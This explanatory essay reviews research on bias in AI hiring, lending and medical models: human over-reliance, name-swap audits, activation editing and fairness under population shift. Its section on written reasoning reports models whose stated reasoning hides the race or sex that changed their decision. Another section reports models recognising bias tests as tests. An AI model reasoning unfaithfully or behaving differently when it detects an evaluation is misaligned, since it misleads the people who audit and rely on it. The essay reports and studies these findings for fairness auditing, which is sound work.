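Wilson and colleagues studied how far people follow biased recommendations that come without explanation. Their 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student or community groups indicated each candidate's race.

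Participants did the first round alone and the next three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The analysis covers 1,526 rounds and excludes those in which participants chose the unqualified candidate or an error affected the recommendations. The results below are for high-status jobs.

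| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who had shown no clear racial preference on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, whichever race it favored, and resisted the severe bias only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were swayed by some of them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't address this influence.

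However, the experiment gave people little reason to resist the AI's advice. When four candidates are equally good, the employer loses nothing by using that advice to break the tie. Participants also had almost no chance to detect a pattern, because each of them saw only one severely biased round. An AI that picked two of the four good candidates at random would choose both white ones one time in six, so one such round is weak evidence of bias.

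Real recruiters may have the same difficulty. A recruiter filling one vacancy sees a plausible shortlist, and the bias becomes obvious only when someone looks at the shortlists for a hundred vacancies together. Explaining each recommendation would not give recruiters that combined view, although this experiment did not test explanations.

### Training and better explanations

Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status, and employers use similar exercises in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that training might help.

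Another approach is to explain the model's bias instead of its individual predictions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a chart showing how strongly an AI was biased, against which ethnic group, and how much each input contributed. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole, based on profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and charts. The researchers simulated the AI and filled the charts with random numbers to control how biased the AI appeared.

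They report that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and on white parole candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was smallest with the charts. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who judges four candidates from each group and gets one more right in one group than in the other has a gap of 25 percentage points.

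The last column below gives the average gap for a reviewer with no racial bias who has a 60% chance of being right about each person, roughly the accuracy of these participants.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

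Chance alone could therefore produce a decline like the one in the study. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but this calculation suggests that they matter a lot. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

The idea is worth that test because a chart of results by group shows reviewers outcomes that a list of inputs leaves out. The chart would also have to be easier to read. Participants correctly identified the size of the AI's bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the version with charts the hardest to use.

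### From online participants to employees

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals in the task they were given, and they worked on it for an hour or less. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) argues that such simplified tasks are a poor guide to real work and calls for trials with the people who use the systems. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the résumé experiment, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that privacy concerns make hiring data almost impossible to obtain.

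Employees might do better than online participants. A loan officer knows which facts about a borrower matter, may learn later who repaid, and can learn over months how one model tends to behave. But employees might do worse if they have hundreds of files to get through or a manager who asks them to justify every departure from the system's advice.

Limited evidence suggests that experience does little to help reviewers correct a biased AI. Wilson's participants who had hired or managed people followed the AI about as much as the others, although few were probably full-time recruiters. The hospital's doctors, who were professionals making real decisions, also corrected little. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

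Online experiments may understate reviewers' own bias. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to real US employers, and the résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Wilson's participants showed no such preference when they worked alone. Attitudes may have improved since 2004, but people may also choose more carefully when they know researchers will see their answers.

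A company could test its own reviewers by giving them a set of past cases, showing the explanations to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing the two halves' accuracy and their final decisions by group. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend measuring final decisions in this way instead of asking people how fair the system seems. The company should also record each recommendation separately from the reviewer's decision. If it keeps only the final list of people hired or refused, it cannot tell whether a gap between groups came from the software or the reviewer.

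## Language models that screen résumés

A company can find out whether a gap comes from the software or the reviewer by testing the software without the reviewer. The tester gives the language model a résumé, asks whether to interview the candidate, then changes the name and asks again. Economists have long sent employers matched résumés in this way, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in 2004. The test is easy to run on a language model, which can answer thousands of such requests in a day. Each request starts afresh, so the first answer can't influence the second. The tester can also change the rest of the prompt to see whether a finding of no gap still holds.

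### How many résumés a name-swap test needs

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 résumés through a model, each once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black name. In 940 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 40 pairs only the Black-named version gets an interview, and in 20 only the white-named version does. The interview rate is therefore higher for the Black-named versions by (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or two percentage points. To test whether this gap is due to chance, the tester needs only the 60 pairs with different answers. If names had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen about 1.4% of the time.

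A tester planning ahead has to allow for samples in which a real gap looks smaller than it is. The number of pairs to aim for is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

where *g* is the gap and *d* is the share of pairs with different answers. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a two-point gap with 6% of pairs differing, *n* is 7.85 × 0.06 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,180 pairs.

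The number of résumé pairs needed to detect a gap depends heavily on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models, and the share of pairs with different answers ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 450 pairs at the lowest share and 3,000 at the highest. A ten-point gap would take only 110 pairs if 14% of them had different answers.

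### What company details did to the results

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the best-known test of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and used names and pronouns to signal race and sex. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet) and four open models, which anyone can download and run (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Developers have since replaced most of these with newer versions.

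Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another told it not to favour or penalise historically disadvantaged groups. The researchers ran all four and averaged the results.

With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero, at about two points or less in the open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting, so an 11-point gap implies acceptance rates of roughly 45% and 34%, and an impact ratio of about 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Recruiters might not correct such a gap, since participants in Wilson's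 résumé experiment largely followed moderately biased recommendations.

The commercial models were just as sensitive to the prompt.

| Prompt given to the commercial models | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta details, yes-or-no answer | 6–9 points |
| Meta details, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, but accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

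Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for one combination of model, company and instruction. Whenever company details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's references to diversity were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those passages, and they did not find the cause.

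An employer that had tested only the simple prompt would have wrongly concluded that its instruction worked. Such instructions may still have reduced the gaps, however, since every prompt in the main comparison contained one and the gaps might have been larger without them.

Extra detail does not always make bias worse. The realistic prompts contained plenty of information about the company but no detailed job description. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models in an Indian context, reports little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description to match against. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that changing the vocabulary of a job posting, for example from assertive words to caring ones, reliably changed models' gender bias. An employer therefore has to test the exact prompt it uses and retest whenever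 it rewrites the job posting.

### Removing the name

If instructions are unreliable, another option is to hide the name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender lowered the gap to 0.14, a change small enough to be chance. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap.

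This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the two versions differed only in the name, and removing it left the model scoring the same text twice. Removal also caused a practical problem, as GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. College names may also signal prestige or region, so race is not the only possible explanation. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines subtler cultural markers in anonymised résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues say these markers include hobbies and languages. Hiding them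 as well would eventually remove information that an employer legitimately wants.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the bias?

Many language models can write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. This text seems like an ideal explanation because a recruiter can read about the candidate in ordinary language, without special software, whereas a SHAP chart only gives each input a number. On a hard problem, the model may also need the intermediate steps to reach the right answer, in which case the text is part of the process that produced it.

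Where the decisions showed a clear gap between groups, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for references to race and sex, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither search found any justification that mentioned race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged this.

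One of those résumés described an engineer with about 20 years of military IT experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model's reasoning described the engineer's skills as transferable, and it recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model cited the same government background and dated résumé format as grounds for rejection. Both versions of the reasoning listed much the same strengths and weaknesses, and the bias was in how much weight the model gave the weaknesses. A recruiter would have to compare the two versions to see this, because either would seem sensible alone.

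Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences. Their software proposes attributes that might sway a decision, edits applications to add or remove each one, and checks whether the decisions change and whether the model's reasoning cites the attribute. The researchers counted an influence as unstated if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, where they used Karvonen and Marks's résumé data, most of the models had unstated race or gender effects, typically of 3 to 5 points.

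The loan results show that a model can use the same financial facts to justify opposite decisions. Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision even though the finances stayed the same. In one example, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

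Race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses for one race-related attribute, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's loan reasoning sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant. A reader can't tell whether that is true without changing the background and rerunning the application.

Experiments outside hiring have found similar results. In a common design, researchers add a suggested answer to an exam question and, when the model follows the suggestion, check whether its reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that the same model gave for opposite answers to the same question. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as the texts for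 matching answers were, much like the two assessments of the military engineer. GPT-4o was an exception, and its reasoning changed with its answer.

These figures come from particular models and tasks, so they don't show that written reasoning never affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that its usefulness for monitoring varies sharply between families of models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links its influence on the answer to the difficulty of the task. Screening is a bad case because a model can reach a yes or no with little reasoning, and almost any résumé contains material to justify either. Recruiters can still use the written reasoning to catch a factual mistake or an openly bad reason, but the absence of any mention of race isn't evidence that race played no part.

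### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond to a *direction* in these numbers, a particular pattern of increases and decreases. If race has such a direction, software can give every candidate the same value along it. The researchers did this with *affine concept editing*, which works as follows for race.

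1. Give the model many short texts that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each group. The researchers used an existing set of artificial decision scenarios instead of the résumés they would later test.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length one. This gives the direction, *u*.
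3. Find where each group's average falls along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move its activations *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. Suppose a layer had only two activations, *v* = (4, 3), and the direction was *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *v*·*u* = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the two groups' averages are at 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4, so the software subtracts 0.8 × *u* from *v* and gets (3.52, 2.36). Every résumé ends up at 4 along this direction but keeps its other differences. The software makes the same correction for sex, and repeats both corrections at every layer for every word fragment.

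In the four open models, the edit cut the gaps to under one point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, which is good evidence that the direction tracks race more generally than a list of names would. The employer doesn't need to know any applicant's race, because only the first three steps use labelled groups. The test used only 111 different résumés, so it could not measure very small remaining gaps precisely.

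The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. MMLU does not test whether a model picks good employees, and the researchers had no data on how candidates would have performed in the job.

In the realistic setting, the edit also raised the smaller Gemma-3's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes like this mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points. Raising one group's rate to match that of another group of equal size raises the average by only half the gap, so even closing a 12-point race gap and a 12-point gender gap would raise it by only about 12 points. The edit probably made this model more likely to accept candidates in general, so an employer would have to reset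 its standards afterwards.

Most business customers can't use the method. They send prompts to a commercial model and get text back, with no access to its activations. Only the developer could edit such a model. An employer could edit an open model that it runs itself, if it had the engineers. The experiment covered only Black and white candidates, men and women, and IT jobs. It did not include commercial models, age or disability.

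The repair also neutralises race without explaining why details about Meta made race matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later tested three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). None of the tools improved another AI's predictions of whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The researchers established causes by editing the prompt and sampling new responses, which cost about $1 to $2 per behaviour. An employer worried about race can test for its effect in the same way, by swapping the names on résumés.

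### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Karvonen and Marks found a bias towards Black and female candidates, but other researchers have found the reverse. The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white names 2.1 points more often than Black ones. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of their models overshot and then improved. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

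The kind of system also matters. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a study of models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description, and do not answer questions or follow instructions. According to Pin, a recruiting software company, these models significantly favoured white names in 85% of the tests for race. Pin also reports that the researchers corrected their gender results in August 2026 because of a coding error, so the finding that the models preferred men no longer stands. The correction may also affect their claim that Black men fared especially badly.

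The same model can favour different groups depending on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models recommended paying women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. An audit that counted only interviews would have missed this pay gap.

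*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) also found lower salary estimates for women. Five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and their estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic", as real referees often do. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar phrases accounted for the rest.

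The result of a bias test can also depend on which clue signals an applicant's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group produced biases of different sizes and sometimes in opposite directions. A test that finds no bias when names signal race is therefore weak evidence about applicants whose race is signaled by a college or club.

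### Tests of newer models

More recent models have done better in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black and white names at rates that differed by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. A candidate's place in a list mattered at least as much as race, and whoever came first had a slight advantage.

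The study also exposed a weakness in the usual method, which is to compare identical applications under different names side by side. The models always ranked these applications as equal, but when asked afterwards what such a prompt was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the researchers also mixed applications of varying quality. The models rarely identified this as a test, and the researchers again found no clear racial gap in hiring.

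These results are encouraging, but the hiring test used only 12 basic profiles and short prompts. The prompts didn't include pages of company culture or tell the models to accept only the top 10%. The study therefore doesn't show whether the newer models would pass the test that the 2025 models failed. It also doesn't show that commercial hiring software is free of bias, and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports substantial racial disparities in that software.

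### From single answers to hiring agents

Some companies now let AI agents handle several steps of screening. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models and a small Llama model with prompts that imitated parts of an agent's work. One had the model act out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and another let it request more information. In four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, scores differed by group more consistently than chance would explain. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest. The differences were small, at most about a third of the models' normal variation between repeated answers, and did not grow as the prompts became more agent-like.

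An earlier draft had reported a much larger problem. The researchers compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. But the spread of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost all the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. Other audits that compare several groups could make the same mistake.

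Each prompt in *AgentFairBench* was a single request, with no real sequence of steps. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared a single request with a longer process on the same model, in which one agent spoke for the employer and another for the candidate. With GPT-5.5, and with the pass mark set so that both methods advanced similar numbers of borderline applications, the single request consistently chose 43 and the two agents 36, with only 24 on both lists. Gao and Jiang did not measure bias, but their result means that an employer can't assume a fair result from one procedure carries over to another, even with the same model.

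Bias might also enter when a model summarizes résumés without making a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote for a later stage of screening. Changing the name on a résumé left the facts in the summary largely the same but subtly altered the praise and criticism, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes tended to make outcomes less stable rather than consistently hurt one group.

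An average gap can hide that kind of harm. If 50 Black candidates and 50 white candidates each lose an interview when their names are changed, the gap is zero, but 100 decisions still depended on the name. An employer testing a hiring agent should therefore run the name swap through the whole process and report both the gap and the number of decisions that change. It should also repeat some runs with the same name, because an agent can make different decisions about the same résumé.

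## Does fairness survive a change of population?

When a bank starts lending in another state, or a hospital installs a model built elsewhere, the people the model assesses change, whereas a name-swap test changes only one detail on the same applicant's résumé. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a company used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. The shift can be sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients' characteristics and symptoms changed so much that one sepsis model issued 43% more alerts and its users temporarily switched it off, according to Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

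Robustness could protect groups from such changes in two ways. A company can test a model on people and places unlike those in its training data before relying on it, or train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

### Which fairness measures carry over

A change of population can alter some measures of fairness while leaving others unchanged. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both of two groups. In the lender's home city, half of each group would repay, so the model approves 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of each, and the impact ratio is 1. In a second city, half of group A would repay but only 30% of group B. With the same 80% and 20% approval rates, the model still approves 50% of A but only 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of B. The impact ratio falls to 0.76, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths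 rule requires.

The error rates in both groups are the same as before, but approved applicants are no longer equally likely to repay. Of the people approved, 80% of those from A will repay and only 63% of those from B.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general result. If only the share of good outcomes changes within each group, error rates that were equal across groups stay equal, while some other fairness measures can change even if the model doesn't. This requires that, within each group, people who repay have the same mix of model inputs in both cities, and that the same holds for people who don't repay. If long job tenure is a sign of reliability in one city and of a dying industry in the other, the error rates will change too. The lender can't tell from the first city's data which kind of change to expect.

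### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training makes a model's average *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions, as small as possible. If *p*(*g*) is the share of records from group *g*, and *L*(*g*) is the model's average loss in that group, training looks for the model that gives

minimum of Σ *p*(*g*) × *L*(*g*)

A group that supplies 2% of the records has 2% of the influence. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020 as *group distributionally robust optimisation*, ignores the groups' sizes and looks for

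minimum of [ largest *L*(*g*) among the groups ]

*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) formulates the same aim as a contest in which one side picks the model and the other picks group weights to make the weighted loss as large as possible. In practice, the software raises the weight of any group whose loss has been high, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains.

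An example shows how the two aims lead to different models. A hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. Patients in group A stay 10 days and patients in group B stay 20, and 90% of the records come from group A. Nothing in the records distinguishes the groups, so the model has to predict the same number for everyone. The loss is the square of the error in days.

| Training | Prediction | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
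|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 days | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Worst-group | 15 days | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Ordinary training places the model near group A because most patients belong to that group. Worst-group training places it at the midpoint between the groups, where reducing either group's loss would push the other's above it. This makes group B's loss much lower than under ordinary training, but nearly triples the average loss.

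The result can be stranger if one group is harder to predict. Suppose stays in group B still average 20 days but now vary with a standard deviation of 10. This adds 100 to group B's loss whatever the model predicts. Ordinary training still chooses 11 days, but worst-group training now chooses 20, because B has the larger loss at every prediction below that. Group A's loss rises from 1 to 100, mostly because of randomness in group B's stays that no model could remove.

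If the records did distinguish the groups, a flexible model could predict 10 days for one and 20 for the other, and both kinds of training would produce that model. Worst-group training therefore helps most when the model is too simple, or the data too limited, to fit every group well.

### Does it work on real records?

Worst-group training has had disappointing results in hospitals, which often have flexible models and plenty of data. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from three databases of health records, the largest covering 212,140 Stanford patients. They compared ordinary training with five versions of worst-group training. They also tried building a separate model for each group, drawing equal numbers of records from each group, and choosing among finished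 models by their worst-group results.

With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training, overall or for particular groups. In one exception, drawing equal numbers from each group reduced the average error in Black patients' estimated risk of death from about 0.65 percentage points to 0.3. When the groups were age bands, worst-group training made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45, and losses tended to be higher where deaths were more common. This resembles the example with the variable stays, and the version of the method that adjusted for death rates worsened predictions the least. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that a hospital wanting better predictions for a group may have to collect more records from it, or more informative ones.

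Later work has narrowed this finding but not overturned it. Worst-group training helps when a model relies on a misleading shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* reports large gains on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most water birds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. In the experiments of *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training left accuracy for the worst group close to zero. Worst-group training partly fixed this, but the improvement was vulnerable to further changes in the population.

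Worst-group training also requires a group label for every training record, which many companies lack. Some methods need no labels and instead concentrate on the records the model gets most wrong. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares three of them with XGBoost, the tree-based program from the lending experiment, on five datasets of the kind businesses keep in tables. The best of the three raised the average worst-group score from 46.0 to 47.8 but lowered the overall score from 72.9 to 70.0. On the Default dataset, two of the methods raised the worst-group score from 30.7 to about 34 and the third lowered it to 19.4, so a lender couldn't know beforehand which result it would get.

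### Changes that should not matter

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) presents a method that IBM researchers helped develop, which builds something like the name-swap test into training. It is based on the idea that some changes to a person's data should never change the model's output.

1. List changes that should not matter, such as replacing a man's name with a woman's, and record how each one alters the model's inputs. Together these alterations form the *sensitive subspace*.
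2. Measure the distance between two résumés in a way that ignores this subspace. Two résumés that differ only in the name are then zero distance apart.
3. For each résumé in the training data, search for the version within a small distance on which the model does worst.
4. Train the model on that version, and repeat.

In simplified notation, training looks for the model that gives

minimum of the average, over all résumés *x*, of [ largest loss on any *x*′ close to *x* ]

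If the model marks candidates down for belonging to a women's chess club, the search can add the club to a strong male candidate's résumé without increasing the distance, and this makes the prediction worse. Training then reduces the penalty for membership, because that is the easiest way to lower the loss.

The protection covers only changes that someone thought to list. It also doesn't address whether the model predicts the right thing, so the hospital risk score, which never used race, would have passed easily.

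Security engineers use a similar search to train image models to resist attackers, but they allow any tiny change to the image. This training can make accuracy less equal between kinds of object. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that it favoured the kinds that were already easy to recognise and sacrificed accuracy on the difficult ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found wider gaps across several datasets and types of model, and attributed them partly to kinds of object that look alike. Both studies compared groups such as cats and trucks, so they are only indirect evidence about people. But they give a company some reason to check the fairness of a model advertised as robust against attack, rather than assume that robustness has made it fairer.

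### Moving a model to another state

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to see what happens when a model trained in one state is used in another. For each state, they trained a model to predict from ten facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000. They measured how much more often it predicted a high income for white people than for Black people. Then they tested each state's model in the other 49.

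A national version of the model had a gap of 17.7 percentage points. Setting a different cut-off for each race reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Correcting each state separately left a similarly small gap, with slightly higher accuracy of 80.2%. The correction lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

The corrections didn't reliably hold in other states. A model with no gap in its home state could have one elsewhere, and both accuracy and the gap could rise or fall. This is less encouraging than the FinRegLab lending experiment, in which the fairer models kept most of their advantage on a second set of applicants. The two results are compatible, because that experiment tested one new population and Ding and colleagues tested dozens.

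Ding and colleagues also warn against relying on larger datasets, arguing that more data cannot remove a gap between groups when the available facts don't determine who earns what. A model trained on about 50,000 people from 1994 correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners (those earning over $50,000) and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. With 1.6 million people from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. These results fit their argument, but the comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994, when about three-quarters of people earned less.

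### Moving a model to another hospital

Chest X-rays contain more information about a patient's race, sex and age than radiologists can see, and a model may use that information as a shortcut to detect disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including worst-group training. They mainly measured differences in how often the models missed disease.

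Among Boston patients, ordinary models' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and younger adults. Some of the corrected models closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then ran all the models on images from other hospitals, including ones in California, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have *larger* gaps elsewhere, and in another three the link was weak.

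An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), shows how this can happen to a single model. At Stanford, it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost exactly the same rate. In Boston, the error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The arithmetic is general:

gap in the new place = gap at home + (change for women − change for men)

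A developer working only with Stanford data can make the first term zero but cannot see the second.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations revealed least about patients' demographics had, on average, smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap where they were trained. But this may not hold for newer systems. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied large pretrained models that developers adapt to particular diseases. They found no consistent relationship between how strongly a model encoded demographics and how fair it was, and they advise measuring fairness directly for each task.

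Some of these gaps may have a simpler remedy than retraining. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at the Boston and Stanford hospitals, giving each model one cut-off for all patients. Differences between racial groups in how well the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones were too small to rule out chance. But in the typical model, the racial groups with the most and fewest false alarms differed by 12 per 100 X-rays in Boston and by 6 at Stanford. The pattern persisted in models that the researchers had pretrained on racially balanced data.

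A hospital could therefore review its cut-offs before paying for a new model, though the researchers did not test that remedy. It would need its own results by race, because the same models with the same cut-offs had gaps of different sizes in the two hospitals.

### Growing old in one place

The population in one place can also change over time. Ding and colleagues found this less of a problem than a change of location. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the racial gap hardly changed, whether or not the researchers had corrected it.

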